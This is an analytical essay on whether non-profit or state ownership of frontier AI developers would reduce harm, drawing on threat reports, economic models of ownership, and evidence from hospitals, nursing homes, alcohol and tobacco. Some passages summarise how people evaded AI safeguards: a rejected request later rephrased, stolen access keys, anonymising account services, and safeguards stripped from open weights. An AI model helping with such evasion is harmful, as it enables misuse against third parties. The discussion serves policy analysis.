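A refusal may also have little effect on the harm. In October 2025 a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned locally run open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, although OpenAI could not confirm that the police had used them. The campaign drew little attention. By late November, none of the campaign videos OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views.

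Any owner that serves the public also faces thieves. One French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. Criminals also sell access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes services that automatically register accounts and give customers anonymous use of the best models. A state-owned chatbot with millions of users would attract the same trade.

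### What prevention costs

Preventing misuse costs money and makes the product worse for honest customers. To monitor a model, the owner has to pay investigators and run classifiers, which are programs that check conversations for signs of misuse. The owner also has to keep records of what people ask, which many businesses dislike. The virologists' platform hid its activity behind a service that promised to retain no data. Anthropic now thinks a developer cannot safely offer advanced help with biology unless it keeps some records and knows who its users are.

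Identity checks add delay and paperwork. Claude blocks some functions because the same skills can be used to defend a network or attack it, and Anthropic has a verification programme that lets security professionals keep using those functions. These professionals have to be verified before they can do ordinary work, and some will presumably choose a competitor that doesn't require verification.

Deciding what to refuse is even harder, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may ask the same question. Fable 5 restricts a wide range of biological questions, so it turns away many honest biologists. Anthropic designed its filter to block help with known biological weapons, so the filter did little to hinder two researchers who were redesigning toxins and venoms. A broader filter might have stopped them, but it would also have blocked people working on painkillers.

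The most expensive measure is to withhold a model from the public. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 to the general public, so it loses whatever those customers would have paid.

As with harmful chatbots, outsiders bear most of the damage, so a profit-seeking owner may spend too little on prevention. But misuse can also damage a company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits and drive away business customers who fear for their own data. The commercial motive can be very strong when a competitor copies a model. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to distillation by Alibaba. The resulting models compete with Claude and do not inherit its safeguards, so blocking the copying protects both Anthropic's business and the public. A non-profit that wanted its work to spread might make less effort to stop it.

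Several of these costs would matter less to a state agency with a secure budget, such as the publicly run laboratories that some reformers propose. It could refuse doubtful requests or delay a release without worrying about sales. It could also check identities against official registers, and the state's intelligence services could warn it about foreign hackers. But private companies exchange warnings too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

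Monitoring is the exception, because it could harm users more under a state than under a company. Given what states have done with AI they control, people may reasonably worry more about a government reading their conversations than about a business doing so. A state might also choose to monitor its own spies, or an ally's, less closely.

Whether a non-profit would stop criminals and spies from misusing its model depends on how much money it has. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) favour open AI in *Position*, but admit that volunteer communities and underfunded organisations cannot reliably sustain safety work. The OpenAI Foundation could afford a large threat-intelligence team, while a small research charity could not.

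### Owners that give the model away

Bans, filters and identity checks all depend on the owner running the model on computers that it controls. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that once the owner publishes the weights, anyone with the files can remove the safeguards or train the model further to give it dangerous new skills. If someone finds a serious flaw, the developer can publish a repaired version, but criminals have good reason to keep using the old one.

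A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's part in the engineering. But the platform uses models that run on local machines, so Anthropic could not switch it off.

Non-commercial developers have often released their work openly. Academics expect to publish their work so that others can check it, and public funders have a good argument for letting everyone use what taxpayers paid for. LAION, a German non-profit that assembles data for training AI, is an influential example. Its LAION-5B dataset, released in 2022, contained links to more than five billion images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. Tan and colleagues, one of whom works at LAION, note that it also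 trained its own models on publicly funded supercomputers.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION-5B dataset included more than 3,000 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a version without the identified links the following August. It could not retrieve copies already downloaded or change models already trained on them. LAION is a non-profit, so the pursuit of profit cannot explain its failure to filter the data properly. A lack of money and staff may explain it better.

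Switzerland's Apertus is a more careful example. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed this language model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code and details of the training data under a licence that allows commercial use. The developers also provide a filter that removes personal data from the model's answers when people have asked for its deletion. They advise users to download an updated filter every six months but cannot make them do so. At present this lack of control matters little for serious misuse, because Apertus is far weaker than the leading commercial models, so a skilled hacker would have little reason to choose it.

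Companies release weights as well, often for commercial reasons. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to publish its Llama models because it did not make money by selling access to them. Open release also made Meta less likely to depend on a rival's closed system. A company can benefit when outsiders improve its model for free, and a company that rents out computing power, such as Alibaba, can charge people to run a model that is free to download. Maor (2026) says in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that customers like open-weight models because they are cheaper, keep data private and offer more control.

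So far, companies have probably created more of the danger from open weights than charities and universities have. Companies made both DeepSeek and Qwen, the language models that the Chinese police user mentioned. Tan and colleagues agree that private companies train most of the powerful open models, and add that these companies usually disclose little about the training data.

The greater risk would come from an owner with a frontier laboratory's resources and a university's habit of publishing. A company that sells access to its model has to keep the weights secret to protect its income, and this secrecy also lets it monitor users. An owner without that income would need another reason to keep them secret. A defence ministry would have one, because publishing the weights would give its best model to its enemies, but a science ministry might not.

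### The case for openness

Defenders of open release reply that secrecy is also dangerous. Thiel could search LAION's dataset because it was public, whereas outsiders cannot search the data behind most commercial models. Tan and colleagues argue that researchers without this access cannot properly verify a company's claims about safety. If only one company or government controls a powerful model, everyone else depends on its good behaviour. Open weights spread that control, so they may reduce misuse by the owner even though they make misuse by users easier.

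Another reply is that closed models have not kept criminals and spies out, as the threat reports show. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese influence operations that used ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had earlier found that China's wider strategy emphasised local open-weight models. OpenAI does not know why these operations used ChatGPT. If the operators thought it was better, closed developers still have some power over them, because a ban forces them to use a worse tool. That power will shrink as open models improve. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

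The two sides partly agree. Seger and colleagues accept that openness had brought large net benefits for most software and AI up to 2023, and object only to the release of some highly capable models, at least at first. Public code helps defenders find and repair faults in ordinary software, but Seger and colleagues expect this advantage to weaken for powerful models, whose faults are harder to repair. Tan and colleagues concede that open models are often less safe than closed ones, and want public money to fund safety work and public institutions to host the models. Such a host could monitor the people who used its service, but not anyone who downloaded the weights.

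Seger and colleagues prefer structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights but lets researchers and auditors study the model. A charity or a public laboratory could do this as easily as a company, but it would then have to pay for the same investigators and identity checks and face the same complaints from honest users.

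## What does economic theory predict when the owner changes?

Economists have two well-known models of ownership, one for states and one for non-profits, and neither implies that one kind of owner is always better. In the first, state ownership does better when cutting costs causes a lot of damage that no contract can prevent, while private ownership does better when the damage is small, or when there are few costs to cut and state employees have weak reasons to improve the service. In the second, a non-profit skimps less on quality than an ordinary company, but founders have less reason to choose that form when they could make a fortune. Both models concern people who could gain by lowering quality, so they fit commercial harm better than the other three routes.

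### What a contract cannot cover

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from the fact that real contracts have gaps. Some quality is non-contractible, meaning that both sides can see it but no court can enforce it. If a government could write a perfect contract, it could give a company the same instructions as its own employees and get the same result, so it would not need to own anything.

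Their examples come mostly from prisons. Esmor, a private company, ran a detention centre in New Jersey for people awaiting deportation. Its contract specified the types of workers it had to hire, but Esmor could still hire former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

Much of AI safety has the same problem. A law can require a developer to test its chatbot for flattery, and a court can check that the tests took place. But the court would find it much harder to judge whether the testers looked hard enough, or whether OpenAI's managers should have listened to the testers who doubted the flattering update.

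### Cutting costs and improving quality

In Hart and colleagues' model, a government pays a manager a fixed price to run a facility such as a prison. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The manager can also put effort i into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after subtracting the cost of providing the improvement. All these amounts are in money, and each unit of effort costs the manager 1. At an AI developer, e might be time spent finding ways to run fewer safety tests, and i might be time spent inventing a better safeguard. The government need not be the customer, because regulations have gaps just as contracts do, as Hart and colleagues point out.

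A prime marks the effect of one more unit of effort, so c′ is the extra saving, b′ the extra damage and β′ the extra improvement. Both c′ and β′ shrink as the manager puts in more effort. She keeps adding effort until the next unit would gain her only 1, which is what it costs her. Which gains and losses she counts depends on who owns the facility.

| Case | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
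|---|---|---|
| Ideal for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | ½β′ = 1 |
| State owner | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

In the ideal case, the manager subtracts the damage from the saving and counts the full value of every improvement.

A manager who owns the facility can cut costs without asking anyone, because the contract does not forbid it and she has the residual control rights. She keeps the whole saving while the public bears the damage, so she ignores b′. To be paid for an improvement, however, she has to agree a new price with the government. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally, so she counts only half of β′.

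A manager who works for the state needs an official's permission for either kind of change. The official cares about quality, so the two bargain over the saving minus the damage, and b′ again affects the manager's choice. But she gets at most half of the gain, and less if the state can replace her and still use some of her ideas. The share of the gain that depends on her is λ (lambda), which ranges from 0 if anybody could carry out her ideas to 1 if nobody else could.

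A private owner therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while a state manager does too little of both. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower. A company that skimped on testing might still invent better safeguards than a ministry would.

### A worked example

Suppose that e units of cost-cutting save c = 4√e and do damage b = θe, where θ (theta) is the damage per unit. Suppose also that i units of effort on improvements create value β = 4√i, and that nobody can replace the state manager (λ = 1). The saving from a little more cost-cutting is then c′ = 2/√e per unit. A private owner ignores the damage and stops when this saving equals 1, so she chooses e = 4 whatever the value of θ. A state manager gets half of the saving minus the damage, and so stops when ½(2/√e − θ) = 1. This gives e = 0.79 if θ is 0.25 and e = 0.44 if θ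 is 1. Both choose i = 1, because the state manager, like the private owner, gets half of the value of improvements.

The total surplus, beyond what the basic service is worth, is the saving plus the improvement, minus the lost quality and the effort.

| Damage | Case | Saving | Lost quality | Improvement | Effort | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.25 | Private owner | 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
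| θ = 0.25 | State owner | 3.56 | 0.20 | 4 | 1.79 | 5.57 |
| θ = 0.25 | Ideal | 6.40 | 0.64 | 8 | 6.56 | 7.20 |
| θ = 1 | Private owner | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| θ = 1 | State owner | 2.67 | 0.44 | 4 | 1.44 | 4.78 |
| θ = 1 | Ideal | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

Private ownership is slightly better when cost-cutting does little damage, because the state manager passes up savings that would hurt hardly anyone. State ownership is clearly better when the damage is large, and the ranking changes at a θ of about 0.41.

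The state's advantage also depends on λ. If the state could keep half of the gains without its manager, λ would be 0.5, and the state's surplus at θ = 1 would fall from 4.78 to 3.03, barely above the private owner's 3. A state laboratory that treated its researchers as interchangeable could therefore lose nearly all of its advantage, even where cost-cutting does serious damage.

Hart and colleagues assume that an extra cost cut never does more damage than it saves. They call this assumption important and admit that it could fail, for example if a contractor saved money by not training its guards. It could easily fail for frontier AI, since a test that a developer skips to save a week might have caught a flaw whose harm to other people far outweighs the value of that week. If θ is 2, the surplus under private ownership is −1, so society would be better off if the owner had made no changes.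 The surplus under state ownership is still 4.25. This is the best theoretical argument for taking dangerous work away from private owners, but it depends on an official who counts the damage honestly.

### Is frontier AI more like a weapon or an army?

Hart and colleagues apply their model to several industries, and two of their conclusions have opposite implications for who should own AI. One is that private companies are better suited than the government to making weapons. A government can write performance requirements for a weapon and test whether it meets them, so the contract limits the damage from cost-cutting. Weapons also need constant improvement, and private companies have stronger incentives to improve them.

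But they want the state to own the police and the armed forces. A private company that owned a country's nuclear missiles could refuse to use them in an emergency unless the government paid it a fortune, or threaten the country itself. A general might try the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason. It would have to wait for a company to break its contract before acting, and by then it might be too late.

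Frontier AI has something in common with both weapons and armies. Developers need new ideas to make models safer as well as more capable, which favours private ownership. But it is hard to specify how safe a system must be when it can do almost anything. The government also takes control of a weapon on delivery, whereas a company can usually change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. The Department of War's complaint about Anthropic, that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful uses, resembles the argument against private armies. The comparison with armies gets stronger as governments depend on models for more of their work.

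Competition could also favour private ownership. If customers can judge quality and choose among many suppliers, a company that lowers its quality has to lower its price too. Hart and colleagues show that, in the extreme case, private ownership gives the ideal result. They think this argument works well for schools but less well for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has withheld care to save money. Chatbots are closer to hospitals. Users preferred the flattering version of ChatGPT in OpenAI's trials, so competition for those users rewarded flattery.

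### Corruption and patronage

The official in the basic model is honest and wants what is best for society. Hart and colleagues also consider politicians who are not like this.

Suppose a corrupt politician decides whether to privatise a prison and then leaves the contract to an honest official. A private owner would get half of the total surplus by bargaining with that official, so she would pay a bribe of up to that amount to become the owner. A future state manager would pay nothing, because the official could replace her before she had a contract. The politician therefore always prefers to privatise, even when state ownership would be better for society. At θ = 1 in the example, the politician could collect up to 1.5 for a decision that leaves society nearly 1.8 worse off, leaving aside the value of the basic service.

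The leading American AI developers are already private, so this argument applies to them in reverse. An owner who feared nationalisation would have a similar reason to pay politicians to prevent it. Corruption would then tend to keep AI private even if the public would gain from nationalisation.

Patronage has the opposite effect. Politicians may keep a service in state hands to give jobs or high wages to people who will vote for them. This can even raise quality above the level worth paying for, as Hart and colleagues suspected of some European state airlines. A state AI laboratory with too many safety testers would be wasteful but not dangerous. Patronage would be more harmful if politicians chose the laboratory's leaders for loyalty instead of skill.

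Hart and colleagues (1997) conclude that corruption weakens the case for private ownership and patronage strengthens it, so a reformer needs to know which is the bigger problem. In *State Versus Private Ownership* (1998), Shleifer counted both as reasons for private ownership and argued that governments can meet many social goals through contracts and regulation. The two treatments of corruption are easier to reconcile because the 1997 model considers only bribes taken when the state hands over an asset, whereas a corrupt government that keeps running an AI laboratory has chances to take bribes every day.

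### Why anyone trusts a non-profit

The usual explanation of non-profits is contract failure, a theory that the legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). In some markets, customers cannot easily judge what they are buying or bargain over it. A patient in an emergency has no time to compare hospitals, and a donor to a distant famine cannot check that the food arrived. Such people may prefer a supplier under the non-distribution constraint, because its managers gain less by cheating. Hansmann thought the theory much weaker for services that non-profits typically sell than for those that donors typically fund. Ellman argued in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) that it should be limited to donors. A chatbot company's income comes mainly from sales, so the theory applies less well to it.

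In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turn the idea into a model in which even a selfish founder might choose to run a non-profit. Customers in the model know what quality to expect, but they pay in advance and cannot go to court if the quality is poor. Parents are in a similar position when they pay a school's fees and the school then hires cheaper, less competent teachers.

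The founder of a non-profit cannot take its surplus as cash. She can spend it on perks such as better offices, free meals or longer holidays, but she would rather have the cash. A dollar of surplus is therefore worth d dollars to her, where d is less than 1.

This weakens her reason to cut corners. Let E be the effort she puts into cutting costs and K(E) the resulting saving. The founder of an ordinary company raises E until K′(E) = 1, as the private owner of a prison does, while the founder of a non-profit raises it only until dK′(E) = 1. If the formula for savings is still K = 4√E and d is one half, her effort falls from 4 to 1. She then saves 4 instead of 8, and at θ = 1 the damage falls from 4 to 1.

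Glaeser and Shleifer's published model describes this choice in terms of quality, q, which costs c(q) to provide. The founder also loses b, in reputation or peace of mind, for each unit of missing quality, whichever kind of organisation she runs. A company raises quality until c′(q) = b, and a non-profit until d·c′(q) = b. The non-profit provides more because its founder values each unit of surplus at only d, which is less than 1.

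### Why high profits spoil the bargain

The founder chooses the non-profit form only if customers pay enough extra for better quality to offset what she loses by taking her reward in perquisites. A small example shows why her choice depends on how profitable the business is. Suppose a quality of q costs q²/2, b is 1 and d is one half. The company then provides a quality of 1 and the non-profit a quality of 2. Customers want a quality of 3 and pay 4 less for each unit below that.

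| Price of a perfect product | Form | Price | Surplus | Worth to the founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Company | 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | Non-profit | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 20 | Company | 12 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | Non-profit | 16 | 14 | 6 |

The last column subtracts the harm to the founder's reputation or conscience. In both markets, the non-profit provides better quality and earns a bigger surplus. Customers pay 4 more for its quality in both markets, but the founder's loss from not being able to take the cash grows with the surplus. In this example, she switches to a company once a perfect product would sell for more than 13.

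Glaeser and Shleifer therefore expect non-profits in activities that are not very profitable or that depend on donations. Frontier AI was once such an activity. Investors now value OpenAI so highly that the model predicts a selfish founder would choose a for-profit company, even if customers would be safer with a non-profit. A legislature could require a developer to be a non-profit, but its managers would then have a strong reason to look for a way to escape the requirement.

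The non-profit form protects customers only if the founder cannot later turn the organisation into a for-profit company and take the accumulated surplus. Glaeser and Shleifer thought that American law made a founder's promise not to do this fairly credible, because it restricted what happened to the money after a conversion, although they knew of some abuses among hospitals.

The promise holds at full strength only if the founder expects never to convert. If she thinks there is an even chance that she will be able to cash out one day, a dollar of surplus is worth 75 cents to her instead of 50. In the cost-cutting example, her effort rises from 1 to 2.25. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring was a large test of this condition. Oliver Hart signed an open letter against the original plan, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*.

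### Who watches the managers?

Glaeser and Shleifer's founder provides good quality partly because she loses something by providing poor quality. If she loses nothing (b is zero), neither a company nor a non-profit has a reason to provide more than the lowest quality. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) challenges this part of the theory, arguing that poor quality saves effort as well as money, so a non-profit manager who wants an easier life also has a reason to cheat. It concludes that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy. For AI, the objection matters most for dull work such as checking old safeguards, which a lazy manager would neglect under any owner.

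A non-profit also has no shareholders to remove a bad manager. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that state attorneys general generally lack the resources and incentives to monitor non-profits carefully. But they argue that an authentic purpose can take the place of shareholders by guiding managers, motivating staff and giving outsiders a standard to enforce. Part of their evidence is that non-profits control successful businesses whose customers can easily judge the product, such as the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture company IKEA. They also believe a purpose works only if it is authentic, and they oppose laws that make companies adopt one. If they are right, a developer forced to become a non-profit would gain less than one whose founders had chosen it.

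Glaeser and Shleifer's model gives another reason for the same caution. Founders who care more about quality are more likely to choose non-profit status, so some of the good behaviour of existing non-profits comes from the people they attract. Converting an AI company to a non-profit would weaken the profit motive but leave the same people in charge.

The researchers might be the most influential of those people. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, argues that non-profits tend to drift towards the wishes of their elite workers, especially as the organisations grow richer and depend less on donors and customers. For instance, donors and clergy originally dominated American universities, but professors and senior administrators later took over. Glaeser does not think this does great harm, since competition keeps most non-profits reasonably honest. At a rich AI non-profit,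 the result would depend on what the best researchers wanted, which might be more safety work or the most powerful model they could build.

Warren explains in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives* that non-profits behave more like companies when money is short, because the dollars that keep an organisation open are almost as valuable to a non-profit as to a company. In the model, d is close to 1 for those dollars. Glaeser and Shleifer likewise find that unrestricted donations raise a non-profit's quality, because its managers then have less use for another dollar of surplus. A non-profit AI developer that relied on subscriptions to stay open would therefore behave more like a company.

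### The owner who cares most

*Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2001) models services whose benefits nobody can keep to themselves. It suggests that the best owner might be whoever cares most about the result, even if somebody else has the skills.

In their example, only the government knows how to improve a school, and the improvement would cost it 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to an educational charity. If the government owns the school, the charity knows that the government will finish any improvement it has started, so the charity refuses to contribute. The government would then spend 2 to gain 1, so it does nothing. If the charity owns the school, neither side can finish the work without the other. They split the total benefit of 6 equally, so the government gets 3 for spending 2 and makes the improvement.

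Safety from a dangerous AI model is also a benefit that people share. Besley and Ghatak argue that the owner should be whoever cares most about such a benefit, so a charity or a ministry could own a laboratory even if it lacks the engineers. But they do not identify who cares most, and they assume that the owner cannot easily hand over control later. A charity that sold its control to investors would break that assumption.

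### Strangers, rivals and owners who want the harm

The models are least informative about harm to people who don't use the AI. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, customers pay more for quality they expect to enjoy themselves. If a criminal uses AI-written code to lock a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer, and the developer's customers will not pay much extra to protect it. A non-profit's manager would give up less than a company's manager by paying for that protection, but she would pay for it only if she cared about strangers or feared for her reputation.

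Hart and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the government represents everybody in society except the manager. Their state owner therefore counts the damage to the hospital, though perhaps not to a hospital abroad. The model assumes good government and includes no mechanism that would make a real government behave this way.

The models also leave out races between rival developers. Hart and colleagues assume that only one facility can supply the service, so the manager loses nothing by taking longer over safety. In a race, every owner would hurry, and how much would depend on the rivals as well as the owner. Economists have other models for races, and those models matter most for proposals to combine the laboratories into a single state project.

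The most serious gap concerns an owner who wants the harmful use itself. Suppose a manager can save money by removing the safeguards that stop officials from searching private messages. An honest government counts the lost privacy as damage, but a government that wants a list of its critics counts it as a gain, so the sign in front of b′ changes from minus to plus. At θ = 1 in the worked example, the state manager then stops when ½(2/√e + 1) = 1, which gives e = 4. This is the same amount of cost-cutting as under the private owner who ignored the damage, and at any higher θ the state does more.

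The non-distribution constraint would not stop an owner who wants power, because it weakens only the incentive to seek money. A government can dismiss a disloyal general, but Hart and colleagues' model includes nobody who can dismiss the government.

The table applies this reasoning to the four routes to harm, comparing each new owner with a profit-seeking company.

| Route to harm | Under a non-profit | Under a state | What the prediction depends on |
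|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial harm | Less, because managers gain less from cutting corners | Less where cost-cutting does great damage, but possibly slower improvement | For a non-profit, secure funding and no prospect of cashing out; for a state, officials who count the damage and staff with reasons to innovate |
| Misuse by users | A little less at most, since customers pay little to protect strangers | Less if the government counts the victims | Whether the people in charge care about outsiders, including foreigners |
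| Misuse by the owner | No clear change, since the rule limits money and not power | More if the government wants the harmful use; less if the main danger is a private owner who could hold the state to ransom | Who can remove the people in control |
| Race pressure | No clear change | No clear change while rivals remain | How many rivals there are and how far ahead they seem, which both models leave out |

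## Have non-profit and state owners done less harm in other industries?

Non-profit nursing homes tend to give somewhat better care than for-profit ones, and people usually buy less alcohol where the government runs the shops. But government-owned power plants break pollution rules more often than privately owned ones, and governments working in secret caused some of the worst contamination of the twentieth century. The type of owner seems to matter less than whether the owner needs the revenue from the harmful activity, can be punished by an independent body, and works in secret.

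There are too few frontier AI developers to compare statistically by type of owner. Researchers can make that comparison for hospitals and water utilities because there are thousands of them. Neither industry closely resembles AI, but each has something in common with part of the problem of AI misuse.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

American charities and companies run similar hospitals. Fourteen studies compared deaths at the two kinds among about 36 million adults admitted between 1982 and 1995. In their combined results, the risk of death was 2 percent higher at for-profit hospitals, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 3.8 percent. If 100 of every 1,000 patients died at a non-profit hospital, about 102 would die at a for-profit one. Among 243 maternity hospitals, the risk of death around birth was 9.5 percent higher at the for-profit ones.

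These patients were not randomly assigned to hospitals, but the researchers adjusted for how ill they were. This generally made the non-profits look better, so sicker patients at for-profit hospitals probably do not explain the gap. Staffing may explain part of it. When two of the studies also adjusted for the number of skilled staff, the gap shrank from 6 to 4 percent in one and from 3 to 1 percent in the other. For-profit hospitals employed fewer highly skilled people per bed, which is the kind of cost-cutting that the economic models predict.

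The pooled figures leave out studies of hospitals that had changed their type of ownership. Many reformers want AI companies to make such a change, and a company that a law turned into a charity may differ from a hospital that began as one.

Later evidence on hospitals is mixed. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71 percent of nurses at for-profit hospitals reported unsafe staffing, compared with 54 percent at non-profits, even though the for-profits had much higher operating margins. But *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that 6.26 percent of heart-attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals, compared with 6.53 percent at non-profits. The for-profits also spent about $4,300 less per patient on that stay, although more of their patients had to return within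 30 days.

Dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, is a clearer exception. *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* found similar risks of death at both kinds of American centre between 1998 and 2003. The for-profit centres removed more waste from the blood, a standard measure of good treatment, but had a smaller share of their patients on the waiting list for a transplant. Differences between the patients could explain this gap, but a patient who gets a new kidney no longer needs dialysis, so an owner that wanted to keep its customers would also have little reason to add them to the list. The owner of a companion app faces a similar choice when a lonely user starts to make friends elsewhere.

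The evidence from nursing homes favours non-profits more consistently. Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009), in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant difference favoured non-profit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The others were less consistent. When the reviewers pooled the most common measures, non-profit homes had 11 percent more or better-qualified staff and 9 percent lower odds of pressure ulcers (sores from lying too long in one position). Non-profits also used physical restraints less and failed fewer inspection standards, but these differences could have been due to chance. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* reports an estimate by Comondore and colleagues that residents would have about 7,000 fewer pressure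 ulcers if non-profits ran every American nursing home.

*Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* found a similar pattern in Australia. In cities, residents of for-profit homes had a 13 percent higher risk of death than residents of non-profit homes, and the difference was 17 percent in nearby regional areas. But they were no more likely to have an emergency visit or an unplanned hospital stay. If their care was much worse, we would expect more of both, unless the for-profit homes were also slower to send people to hospital.

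### When the profit motive gets stronger

Charities and companies differ in more than the profit motive, so comparing them cannot easily isolate its effect. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) comes closer by studying nursing homes that were already for-profit and were then bought by more demanding owners, private equity firms. These firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and have strong incentives to make a profit quickly. Between 2000 and 2017 they bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes, in 128 deals. The study used records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans.

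After private equity bought a home, deaths there rose by only about 2 percent relative to homes it had not bought. But the purchased homes also took in healthier patients than before, which could hide the effect of worse care. To account for this, the researchers compared patients who lived at different distances from private equity homes. Living closer made a person more likely to go to one, but had no visible connection with how ill the person was. From this comparison, the researchers estimated that going to a private equity home raised the risk of dying during the stay or the 90 days after it by 11 percent.

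The hours worked by nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, fell by 3 percent. The homes had more registered nurses for the sickest patients, whose care does not seem to have worsened. Interest payments more than tripled, and the homes paid more in rent and in fees to their new owners. Quality fell most in homes that got an unusually large share of their revenue from Medicare, so public funding did not prevent the decline.

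Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that private equity firms do not choose nursing homes at random and that some patients may have benefited. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio found little decline in quality, though it did not look at deaths. Other researchers found that homes owned by private equity firms did as well as or better than other homes during the COVID-19 pandemic.

These results suggest that, for AI, the kind of investor matters as well as whether a developer has investors. A developer that has to satisfy impatient lenders may cut more corners than one with patient shareholders, even if both are ordinary companies. Nursing homes resemble consumer chatbots in that many of their customers are vulnerable and cannot easily judge the service. But nursing homes do not race their rivals to build something new, and criminals cannot use them to attack strangers. The evidence from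 nursing homes therefore applies mainly to commercial harm, which it suggests non-profit ownership reduces modestly.

### Alcohol: a seller that does not push

Some products do more harm the more people use them, so an owner trying to limit harm would have to be willing to sell less. When Prohibition ended in 1933, several American states allowed only government-run shops to sell alcohol. Many later let private retailers take over. *Effects of Alcohol Retail Privatization on Excessive Alcohol Consumption and Related Harms* (Hahn, Middleton et al., 2012) reviewed 17 studies of 12 such privatisations in the United States, Canada and Finland. Sales per person of the newly privatised drinks rose by a median of 44.4 percent. Sales of drinks that the state still controlled fell by only 2.2 percent, so people were mostly drinking more instead of switching drinks.

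Prices generally went up after privatisation, so cheaper alcohol does not explain the increase. Private retailers opened more shops, kept them open longer, stocked more brands and advertised more.

The size of the effect is very uncertain, with the middle half of the estimates ranging from 4.5 to 122.5 percent. After Iowa privatised wine sales in 1985, one research team estimated that they had risen by 93 percent, while another found a lasting increase of only 0.5 percent. The teams used different statistical models and periods, and the first also counted wine coolers, which are sweet drinks made with wine.

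Evidence on harm is thinner than evidence on sales. In Iowa, night-time car crashes fell by 1.6 percent and liver cirrhosis by 5.5 percent after privatisation, but the researchers did not compare these falls with trends elsewhere. The best evidence comes from Sweden, which in 1977 took medium-strength beer out of private shops and returned it to the state monopoly. Over the next four years, hospital admissions for alcoholism and related conditions fell in every age group, including by 20 percent among people aged 10 to 19. Injuries from car crashes also fell, but admissions after assaults rose in three of the four age groups.

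The Swedish reform cut the number of places selling this beer by 97 percent, from 11,550 to 300. A cut that large might have had much the same effect under private owners. Hahn and colleagues quote a related warning that some privatisations replace a commercially minded public seller with a tightly regulated private one, in which case the usual result might not follow.

A state chatbot might likewise be less persistent than a commercial one, sending no messages to tempt people back and letting conversations end. But Sweden could stop other shops from selling the beer, whereas a government that ran a restrained chatbot would have to deal with commercial rivals, foreign services and open-weight models. The users most at risk might switch to those.

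### Tobacco and lotteries: when the treasury needs the sales

State ownership has not kept cigarette sales down in China, Egypt and Laos, where state-owned companies dominate the market. Sales rose in all three countries between 2018 and 2023, while global sales fell, according to The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025). The news organisation also reports that seventeen countries and Taiwan hold stakes in tobacco companies, which together make more than half of the world's cigarettes.

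Governments that own tobacco companies have a conflict of interest because their treasuries profit when cigarette sales rise, while their health ministries are supposed to reduce smoking. All governments that tax tobacco have some version of this problem, but a tax also discourages smoking by making cigarettes more expensive.

China Tobacco, the country's state monopoly, has had influence over tobacco policy that a private company would have to lobby for. The industry ministry that oversaw it was for years also responsible for carrying out the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The Examination reports that China Tobacco has had a seat on the committee that sets tobacco policy and that the government let it weaken the Chinese translation of the treaty. The company has also routinely sent at least three employees to treaty meetings as part of the government's delegation.

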